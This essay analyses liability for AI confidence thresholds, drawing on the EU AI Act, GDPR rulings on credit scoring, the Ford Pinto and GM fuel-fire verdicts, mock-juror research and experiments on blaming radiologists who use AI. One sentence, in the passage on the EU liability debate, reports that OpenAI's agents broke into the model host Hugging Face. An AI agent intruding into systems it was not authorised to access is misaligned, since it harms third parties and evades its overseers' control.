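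*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the article through the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, where that principle originated, a firm must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than Hand's formula, under which B is reasonable if a miss is less than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, that limit would fall to about 18 times. The act does not adopt this calculation, so two careful developers could reach different answers.

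Whatever method it uses, the developer will have produced a written record that it foresaw a remaining risk and chose to go ahead. The act also requires technical documentation that includes dated test reports signed by the people responsible. The developer must keep this documentation for ten years, which is also the usual limit for bringing a claim under the product directive. Smaller companies must provide the documentation too, but can use a simplified form.

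The logging duty is weaker. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, but the act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by face recognition. Those logs must show when the system was used, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. The list does not include the similarity score or the threshold, so a log could meet the minimum without showing whether a match scored 81% or 99%. A regulator might argue, however, that the general duty to record risk-related events covers changes to the threshold.

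Developers and deployers must normally keep logs for at least six months, but a patient has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of her injury, the defect and who is liable. If her lawyer requests the log in the eighth month, the confidence score may already have been deleted. The directive's penalty for failing to disclose applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that lawfully deleted the log has a good argument against the penalty. However, it would also have deleted the scores it needs to rebut the presumption of causation.

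The instructions must state the accuracy that the developer measured and that customers can expect. If customers can choose any setting from A to B, reporting a single sensitivity of 95% would mislead those who choose B. The sensible reading is that the developer should report accuracy across the permitted range, though the act does not explicitly require this. A deployer must follow the instructions. If the instructions allow settings up to B and a hospital chooses a higher one, the hospital has breached its own duty, and the log can be used to prove the breach.

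Human oversight does little to catch what the software misses. The act requires developers to let overseers interpret and override the output, and to help them avoid relying on it too much. These measures do not help if the software has removed the scan from the radiologist's list. The developer of such a system can therefore hardly cite her role elsewhere in the process as a safeguard for the patient.

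Breaching most of these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, but the fine does not go to the patient.

### When a deployer takes over the developer's duties

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a modification is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The product directive has a similar test where safety rules do not supply one. Under that test, a change is substantial if the developer did not foresee it in its risk assessment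 and it created or increased a danger.

Suppose the developer's assessment covers every setting from A to B. A hospital that moves from A to B adds 15 misses, but it has probably not made a substantial modification, because the developer planned for that change of setting. If the hospital bypasses a lock and chooses a setting far above B, it may have become the provider, and it may also count as a manufacturer under the directive, which would expose it to liability without fault. No court has decided whether a hospital that changes software only for its own use meets the directive's further condition of putting the modified product into service.

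The more settings a developer assesses, the more it remains responsible for, so it might prefer to assess a narrow range and leave its customers responsible for the rest. But the act also requires it to evaluate foreseeable misuse. As in Colorado, it would therefore be wise to limit the slider to the range it has assessed.

A hospital that counts as a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product its modification did not affect. If the log shows that the model would not have flagged the patient's bleed at any permitted threshold, the hospital can argue that the damage came from the model and not from the threshold setting.

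The original developer stops being the provider of the modified system. The new Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still requires it to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and to provide technical access for testing. A customer with a strong interest in blaming the developer could therefore obtain the developer's private test results about a threshold. These duties do not apply if the developer clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

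### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued unsuccessfully that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. Many developers make the same argument. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details and their weighting secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

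The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

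The court was worried that if only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, SCHUFA may score people only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU's press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), notes that the German court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

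SCHUFA's argument resembles Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The court's answer depends on what those others do. Suppose a company sells the same credit score to two banks and recommends no cut-off. One bank refuses 97% of the applicants who score below 60, while the other examines each file and refuses 40% of them. The company has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. To find out, it would have to ask how the banks use its scores, and a contract clause leaving the decision to the customer would not change the answer.

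The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible as well as the bank, which can still be liable for its own decision. SCHUFA knows how it built the score and the bank knows the cut-off, so each can give only part of the explanation. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might suffice to show how different data would have changed the result. Showing this to a rejected borrower requires the cut-off as well as the score.

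The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA is a controller because it keeps its own files on consumers and calculates scores for its own business. A developer whose bleed detector runs on a hospital's computers under the hospital's instructions is usually not a controller, so the duties would fall on the hospital. The SCHUFA ruling concerns data protection and does not make SCHUFA pay for every loan that a bank wrongly refuses.

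The ruling could still apply widely. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first interpretation of this GDPR rule. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* (Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy, 2024) reports that regulators have suggested the ruling may apply to employment, healthcare and housing. A company that scores job applicants in the cloud and lets employers set the cut-off should take that suggestion seriously.

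### Naming the people who accept a risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 to show that they comply. Those who follow it for the most advanced models must define in advance what level of each "systemic" risk, such as help with large cyberattacks, they would accept. They must set measurable risk tiers based largely on what a model can do, justify them, leave a safety margin and decide whether to proceed. These tiers govern the release of a whole model, while a confidence threshold governs its response to one case, but they produce a similar record of what limit a company set and why.

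The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe who holds each role and, under management's supervision, give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

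A similar rule for hospitals would make it harder to blame a missed bleed on the administrator who raised the threshold when the real cause was the staffing budget. But under the code, a company can still name a risk owner who has little power. The requirement to provide resources reduces that danger only if somebody checks that the company meets it.

### The dispute over a new liability law

The product directive leaves most claims against careless deployers to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI to produce a harmful output or to fail to produce an output. A patient could have used the directive to get the threshold log from the hospital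 itself. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued about reviving such rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its manufacturer liable. She wanted the same for AI. She also wanted a new act to cover testing and development, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face during the summer.

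Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that parts of it have not yet taken effect. Her side thinks Europe needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also said the act is sufficient to deal with the risks of AI agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's own political group, was among those who see gaps in the law.

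Kokalari has a point about timing, since nobody knows yet how well the postponed duties will work. But the AI Act punishes companies without compensating victims, and the product directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals and covers only products that have reached the market or entered service. The withdrawn proposal would not have given van Sparrentak everything she wants either, because victims would still have had to prove fault, whereas the maker of a defective phone charger is liable even without fault.

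## Juries and companies that wrote down the risk they accepted

In the 1970s, American carmakers voluntarily recorded the risks they accepted, and juries that saw some of those records awarded very large punitive damages. The economist Viscusi (2015) argues in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that carmakers responded by no longer analyzing risks on paper. His evidence comes from a few lawsuits and from experiments with mock jurors.

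### The Ford Pinto

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's stylists fixed the shape of the car before its engineers had finished their work, which left the fuel tank behind the rear axle with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests, the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

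A jury could award punitive damages only for something worse than carelessness, such as a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so it mattered what Ford's managers had known. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that the managers knew the tank was vulnerable and left it alone to save money. Two internal reports supported his testimony. The first, from September 1970, warned that meeting a proposed federal standard would probably require moving the tanks, and that the standard would be hardest to meet with the Pinto. The second, which managers discussed in April 1971, set out how much Ford would save by postponing the fixes. The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the result.

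The famous "Pinto memo" is a separate document from these two reports and dates from 1973. It compares the $137.5 million cost of modifying vehicles with benefits of $49.6 million, counting $200,000 for each death prevented. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the article behind the popular version of the story, said that Ford delayed improvements for eight years because its cost-benefit analysis had found them unprofitable.

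Gary Schwartz, a law professor, argued in 1991 that people had misunderstood nearly everything about the memo. According to a summary by Overlawyered, a blog critical of American lawsuits, Schwartz showed that it covered American cars in general, dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end crashes and did not consider what Ford might pay in court. The arithmetic supports the first point. At $11 per vehicle, $137.5 million would pay for 12.5 million vehicles, but only a little over two million Pintos were on the road. Ford wrote the memo in 1973 in response to a proposed safety regulation, and the regulator had itself put the cost of a traffic death at about $200,000 in 1972. The memo also cannot have guided the design of a car that Ford built in October 1971.

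Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs used the memo in court to make Ford look callous. But the appeals court cited the reports from 1970 and 1971 to explain what Ford's managers knew. Those reports show that managers weighed the savings from delay after the car had failed its tests. The case is therefore good evidence that a jury will punish a company for knowingly selling a dangerous car to save a few dollars, but weaker evidence that it will punish a company for doing a cost-benefit analysis.

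### General Motors and the $2.20 fire

A better example of the second kind is the 1999 verdict against General Motors. On Christmas Eve 1993, a speeding drunk driver hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the resulting fire burned Anderson, her four children and a family friend. Panish Law (2024), the firm of one of the family's lawyers, reports that one child needed more than 70 operations and describes a 1973 GM memo as central to the case.

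In the memo, an engineer named Edward Ivey estimated what fatal fuel fires cost GM per car. For a new model year, his figures amount to

55 deaths × $200,000 ÷ 5 million cars = $2.20 per car.

For all GM cars already on the road, Ivey calculated a figure of about $2.40 per car. He added that a human life was "really beyond value, subjectively", and that no design could prevent every fire. The plaintiffs argued that GM could have moved the Malibu's tank farther from the bumper for $8.59 per car, which was more than Ivey's figures would justify even if the change prevented every death.

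Viscusi objects that $200,000 was far too low. The figure resembles what courts paid to bereaved families, which mainly replaces lost income. Economists instead use the "value of a statistical life", based on the extra pay people accept for small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. Using $7 million, the usual estimate around the time of the trial, Viscusi puts the benefit of preventing the fires at $77 per car, so moving the tank "easily" passes the test.

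That conclusion is premature, because the $77 is the benefit of preventing every death, which moving the tank would not have done, and it values lives in 2000 dollars. In 1973 dollars, the $7 million is about $1.8 million, which reduces the benefit to roughly $20 per car. If the $8.59 is also a 1970s price, moving the tank was worthwhile only if it prevented at least 43% of the deaths. It may well have, but a better value of life alone does not show that.

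The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reports that jurors also saw a second memo, about how far the tank should be from the bumper. It says they reached a quick and unanimous verdict after hearing that GM had found it cheaper to settle lawsuits than to move the tank. *GM appeals US$1.2bn Malibu award*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports GM's complaint that the judge had not let the jurors hear about the drunk driver, or that the Malibu was among the safest cars on the road at the time. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. A month later, a judge reduced the total to about $1.2 billion, and GM appealed the reduced award too, according to Just Auto (2000).

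One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Another said there was no evidence that the car was as safe as GM could have made it. No bleed detector could meet that standard, because a lower threshold would nearly always have caught another patient's bleed.

### What the verdicts can prove

Several of the largest awards were reduced or overturned on appeal. In an earlier case about a pickup truck fire, a Georgia jury that had learned of Ivey's analysis awarded $101 million in punitive damages, and jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that GM "knew" about the risk. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1994. The main example besides GM in Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* is a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over a minivan's door latch. Improving the latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. A federal appeals court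 set that award aside in 2001.

The Supreme Court made such awards harder to defend when it said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The original awards in the Pinto and Malibu cases were about 50 and 45 times the compensation. Because of *State Farm*, the California Court of Appeal had to re-examine the Pinto ruling in *Romo v. Ford Motor Co*. Companies still have reason to worry about the publicity from large verdicts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that Ford confidentially settled two Georgia cases after front-page verdicts of $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion.

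Viscusi counts ten punitive awards of $100 million or more against carmakers and finds a risk analysis in five of the cases. This may not be a pattern, because the count leaves out any case in which an analysis helped a carmaker win or led it to fix a fault before anyone sued. The count also cannot separate the effect of the analysis on jurors from the effect of seeing burned children in the courtroom. An experiment can separate these effects by having every juror read about the same injuries.

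### Mock jurors and a company that did the arithmetic

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) presented almost 500 jury-eligible adults with a case about a car's faulty electrical system. In the main versions, a safer design would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, which is $4 million per life saved. A court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and said whether they would award any, and how much.

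In one version, the company did no analysis. It thought there might be some risk but not a significant one, and the car had one of the best safety records in its class. In another, the company valued each life at $800,000, so the new design would cost $40 million and bring $8 million in benefits. In a third, it used $3 million, the federal safety regulator's value at the time, which raised the benefits to $30 million. That was still less than the cost, so the company was not even negligent under Learned Hand's formula.

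A sequel, Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, added two versions with a combined 206 participants. In one, a staff engineer did the analysis but the company never used it. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led it to reinforce the doors and make other improvements, and that it had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
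|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Did an analysis but ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained why it does such analyses | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors awarded more when the company had valued life more highly. Viscusi suspects that they treated the company's figure as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later estimates toward it. Jurors who want to teach a company that it undervalues life have to name a figure above the company's own, which was $800,000 in one case and $3 million in the other. If he is right, a company that corrects Ivey's mistake by valuing life more highly may have to pay a larger award.

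The effect on whether jurors punish at all is much smaller. According to the working paper's abstract, analysis makes punitive awards more frequent, but Viscusi later wrote that it left the frequency unchanged in the $800,000 version. Since 85% of people would already punish a company that had done no analysis, there was little room for an increase. The explanation did seem to help, since its 76% is 13 points below the result for the ignored analysis, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance with about 100 people in each group. The nine-point gap between the explanation and no analysis could be chance, because it is smaller and comes from two separate studies.

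The first three versions are also hard to compare because the company with no analysis believed the risk was insignificant, while the others had calculated that people would die. Participants may have punished those companies for knowing this rather than for writing it down. That would be a fairly sensible reading of the instructions, since conscious disregard of a risk is a common ground for punitive damages. An experiment testing the effect of the document alone would need a company that knew about the ten deaths but kept no record.

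In the second experiment of the 2002 article, mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. In another of Viscusi's studies, *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, 353 people received formulas for setting punitive damages. Under such formulas, a company that gets caught only one time in four should pay four times the harm when it is caught. Few people reached the right figure, and many dropped the formula after seeing a lawyer's request or news of a similar award.

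### What the critics accept and reject

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist MacCoun accepts for the sake of argument that the awards were higher when a company had done an analysis, but he questions Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi blames hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. To demonstrate this bias, researchers have to compare estimates from people who know the outcome with estimates from people who don't, but all of Viscusi's participants knew about the deaths. Viscusi also gave no evidence that participants who read about an analysis thought an accident was more likely.

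MacCoun suggests instead that jurors and economists disagree about values. Many people may think it wrong for a company to trade lives for money, however carefully it does so. If so, better arithmetic will not change their minds, and calling their view a bias assumes that the economists are right. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, makes a related objection to a book that collects these studies and others like them. He finds the result about cost-benefit analysis striking, but complains that the book judges jurors by whether they deter accidents efficiently and ignores retribution, which is also a purpose of punitive damages. He also notes that ExxonMobil partly paid for the research while it was fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but he still judges the work on its merits.

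The people in Viscusi's survey also never deliberated, so their answers may have been harsher or milder than a real jury's. MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, but Feigenson reports that in the book's own experiments with mock juries, deliberation made punitive awards larger and less predictable. A trial would also give the company days, rather than a paragraph, to explain itself. The closest thing to a replication is Viscusi's own sequel, and nobody else seems to have repeated the design with juries that deliberate. The dollar figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a company would pay, although the direction of the effect fits what jurors said after the Malibu trial.

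### Hindsight, and a record made in advance

Judge Frank Easterbrook described the problem of hindsight in a case about a passenger who fell on an escalator after someone pressed the stop button. He wrote that an injured passenger appears in court as "a person, not a probability", while the people whom an easily reached button protects are invisible. A patient with a missed bleed has the same advantage in court over the 792 patients whom threshold B spared a false alarm. Strictly speaking, this differs from hindsight bias, because a juror could estimate the risk perfectly and still care more about the person in front of her.

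Reid Hastie and Viscusi tried to measure hindsight bias with a story about a railroad. One group decided whether the railroad should have to stop running trains over a dangerous stretch of track. The other learned that a train had derailed there and spilled detergent into a river, and decided whether to award punitive damages. Hastie and Viscusi reported that 33% of the first group and 67% of the second decided against the railroad.

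In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert (1999) found serious flaws in the study. Among participants asked to act as jurors, the rise was only from 37% to 59%. The two groups had also read different facts, so they might have answered differently even without hindsight bias. Only those who decided beforehand learned that most derailments do little damage and that a long train often has a single car of detergent, while those who decided afterward learned that a court had already found the railroad negligent. Judges did not clearly do better than jurors. Their average estimate of the chance of a serious accident rose from 20% to 36%, and the mock jurors' rose from 37% to 56%.

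Lempert doesn't doubt that hindsight bias exists, but he suggests that a good record might counter it. Suppose doctors have given 20 million doses of a vaccine, with one serious reaction per 50,000 doses. A jury that hears this has little reason to think the risk was higher just because the plaintiff had a reaction. When nobody has a reliable rate, as with the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, an accident is evidence that the risk was greater than people thought.

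A well-tested threshold is more like the vaccine. If a hospital's file shows that B misses 20 bleeds in 10,000 scans, a juror who knows about one missed bleed can see that the hospital expected a miss in 0.2% of scans. That limits how far hindsight can inflate the juror's estimate of the risk, which should help the hospital argue that its choice was reasonable. But the file also proves that the hospital expected those 20 misses, so a plaintiff seeking punitive damages would argue that it knew of the danger, as the Georgia jurors said of GM.

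None of these experiments tested whether the first effect outweighs the second, and Lempert offers the vaccine only as a case in which bias might not have emerged. A record made in advance may at least reduce hindsight bias more than a warning from the judge does. Lempert mentions a study in which such a warning did not reduce that bias among mock jurors who did not deliberate.

### The ignition switch

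Viscusi thinks fear of verdicts like these helped cause one of GM's worst safety failures. The ignition switch in several of its small cars could slip from "run" to "off" while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from deploying. In 2005 a manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for machinery. By 2007 GM had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not start one until 2014, when the regulator fined it $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the defect. Fortune (2016) links the switch to 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and reports a further $900 million settlement with the Justice Department.

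Viscusi looked for a GM estimate of how many people the faulty switch would kill and found none. GM's own 315-page investigation did not mention one either, but it found that people at meetings would nod in agreement with a plan that nobody intended to carry out, a habit known as the "GM nod". GM told staff in a confidential memo not to write words and phrases such as "defect", "safety", "dangerous", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". Officials classified the switch as a matter of customer convenience.

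A simple analysis would have favored a recall. Multiplying the 13 deaths that GM first acknowledged by the government's value of $9.1 million per life gives $118 million, more than the recall's $100 million cost. Viscusi admits that this relies on hindsight, since GM did not know in 2007 how many people would die.

His explanation is plausible, because the list of banned words looks like a lawyer wrote it, but he concedes that the causal link "is not known". GM's investigators found that engineers had failed to realize that the switch disabled the airbags, so calling the problem one of "convenience" may have been an honest mistake. And a company that wanted to hide a defect from its regulator would avoid the word "defect" even if juries had never punished anyone for a cost-benefit analysis. Staying silent did not protect GM, which paid far more than the recall would have cost in 2007.

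### Protecting a sound analysis

Viscusi proposes a safe harbor for companies that follow the government's procedures for cost-benefit analysis and use its value of life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present the analysis in its defense, but the plaintiff could not introduce it. If the feature was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would not be protected. In a stronger version, companies could file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval, and compliance would be a defense to a negligence claim. The safe harbor would reward a company for using the right method, whereas attorney-client privilege rewards it for having its lawyers request the analysis.

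One objection to Viscusi's proposal is that companies would write whatever numbers protected them. The proposal prevents them from repeating Ivey's error of choosing a low value of life, but they would still choose the other inputs to the cost-benefit analysis, such as the number of deaths they forecast. Suppose GM had done an analysis in 2007, when nobody could have proved that 13 deaths was a better forecast than ten. With a forecast of 13, the recall would have passed the test, and GM would have had no protection for refusing it. With a forecast of ten, the benefit would have been $91 million, the recall would have failed the test, and the plaintiffs could not have shown the jury the analysis unless GM brought it up.

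A hospital that prefers B has a similar opportunity. Suppose a missed bleed raises a patient's chance of death by 0.1 percentage points. At $9.1 million per life, each miss costs $9,100, and the 15 extra misses under B cost $136,500. At the earlier figure of $20 per false alarm, the 792 extra alarms under A cost only $15,840, so the hospital should choose A. But the hospital could instead claim $200 per alarm, to include delays for other patients, and either figure could be sincere. At $200, the extra alarms cost $158,400, so the hospital should choose B.

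Independent review before any accident would help, but Viscusi notes that safety agencies lack the resources to monitor products closely. Another safeguard would be to end the protection when experience contradicts the company's forecast. GM would have lost its protection as reports of deaths came in. This rule may be easier to apply to software than to cars, because a hospital can compare predicted and actual errors every few months, provided that it follows up enough of the scans the software did not flag. Without such a safeguard, the safe harbor would also protect companies that were careless about safety but had lawyers who prepared the paperwork well.

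### From a cost memo to a threshold

Ford's Pinto memo put the cost of a fix at $11 per car, which looked trivial next to a death. An AI threshold should alarm anyone who knows that case, because a plaintiff can tell the jury that a different threshold would have caught this patient's bleed at no extra cost.

In other respects, a threshold is less provocative than a cost memo because it does not put a price on life. A carmaker that leaves out a part saves money for itself or its customers, while a hospital that raises a threshold may protect other patients from delays. MacCoun's clash of values should be weaker when there are patients on both sides. A bare log also contains no dollar figure for jurors to exceed in their award. The plaintiff can supply one, such as the earlier $1,056 for a prompt diagnosis, but the hospital can contest it in a way that GM could not with Ivey's memo.

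The comparison with Ford becomes much closer if the hospital recorded that it chose B to avoid hiring another radiologist. Similarly, a shop that raises its face recognition threshold to avoid wrongly accusing customers is easier to defend than one that lowers it because settlements cost less than theft. Wording matters too. In another case about a Ford that caught fire, a document called a $2 million cost difference "marginal". Economists use the word to mean "additional", but Viscusi thinks it made Ford sound callous. A log entry such as "acceptable misses: 20" could have the same effect.

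In Viscusi's studies, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis, so companies that keep the default and write nothing because they think it safest may still be punished. The lowest share, 76%, was for the company that explained how such analyses had made its cars safer. For a hospital, the equivalent would be a note saying that B lets radiologists reach urgent scans sooner, with the test results attached and a date for checking whether it worked. But the participants were judging carmakers, in cases where no software had made a mistake.

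## Experiments on blame when an AI system took part

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 closely resembles the bleed detector example. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, mostly at Brown University, asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Some participants read that AI software had flagged the abnormality, and some also learned how often the software was wrong.

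### A radiologist on trial

In the experiment, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Each person saw one of five versions of the case. One version involved no AI. In the others, the software had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, with or without a disclosed error rate. When the software had flagged the scan, the disclosed figure was a false discovery rate of 50%, so half of its alerts were false alarms. When it had missed the abnormality, the figure was a false omission rate of 1%, so one in 100 unflagged scans was a miss. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff:

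| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, support for the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher when the radiologist had dismissed a correct AI alert than when no AI was used. Disclosing the AI's false discovery rate removed that increase. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the plaintiff was six points lower than without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Disclosing the AI's false omission rate in that situation cut support from 50% to 34%.

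The cancer case offers much weaker evidence for disclosure. Support for the plaintiff was only 5.6 and 7.1 points lower when the two error rates were disclosed, and with roughly 136 people in each group, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

Bernstein thinks the error rates worked because people otherwise assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the software sound excellent. Participants who saw the 1% figure may instead have reasoned that if such good software missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

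A plaintiff's lawyer could attack both figures. With a false discovery rate of 50%, a scan that triggers an alert has an even chance of showing a brain bleed. By the threshold formula, that chance is high enough to justify acting on the alert if a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm, so the figure arguably makes dismissing the alert look worse. The 1% false omission rate can also mislead, because software that never raised an alert would have the same rate at a hospital where 1% of scans show a bleed.

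### How a threshold could change the radiologist's exposure

The participants learned the error rates but not that these depended partly on a threshold somebody had chosen. In the scan example, moving from A to B lowers the false discovery rate but raises the false omission rate. The threshold also determines how often the radiologist and the software disagree, so it could affect her chance of losing a lawsuit. The experiment did not test this inference.

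Take the 15 patients whose bleeds A flags and B does not. If the radiologist overlooks one of these bleeds under A, she has dismissed a correct alert, and 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in that situation. If she overlooks it under B, the software missed it too, and the figure was 50.0%. If all the patients she misses sue, A reduces her expected number of adverse verdicts only if

misses under A × 0.729 < misses under B × 0.500.

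The alerts would have to prevent at least 31% of her misses among these patients to keep her expected number of adverse verdicts from rising. If they reduced her misses from five to four, one more patient would get a prompt diagnosis, but that number would rise from 2.5 to 2.9. Disclosing the error rates would make both verdicts less likely but would lower the break-even point only slightly, to 30%.

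A developer that sets a low default can therefore protect patients while increasing the legal risk to radiologists, who have no say in the setting. Radiologists would have a reason to ask the hospital for a higher threshold, even if it was worse for patients. Jurors would also get a skewed picture of a radiologist's judgment, because she isn't sued over the hundreds of false alarms she correctly dismisses and they see only the alert she should have heeded. Giving jurors the false discovery rate is one way to inform them about the false alarms.

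### Reading the scan before seeing the alert

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan the AI had correctly flagged for bleeding. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient was given a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

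The 74.7% is close to the 72.9% from the first experiment, which suggests the penalty for dismissing a correct alert is real, at least in this story. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the radiologist in the second version both looked twice and formed an opinion before the software could influence it, and either could have impressed participants. They were more lenient towards a doctor who had missed the same bleed twice, perhaps because they cared more about the effort than the result.

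To get this protection, a hospital would need a record that the radiologist committed to a first reading before the alert appeared. That would be difficult with software that moves flagged scans up the queue, because a scan's position can reveal the alert. The second reading also takes time. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the software misses the abnormality too.

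In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns that the legal risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. They may then order further tests after alerts they believe are false, which costs money and makes patients anxious. The harm from a false alarm, F in the threshold formula, should include the harm from those tests, so fear of lawsuits can change which threshold is best.

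### Following advice and rejecting it

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested a treatment decision instead of a diagnosis. In their story, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient suffers harm in every version. The study recruited a sample of US adults and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The average ratings from the 1,356 people in the analysis were:

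| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

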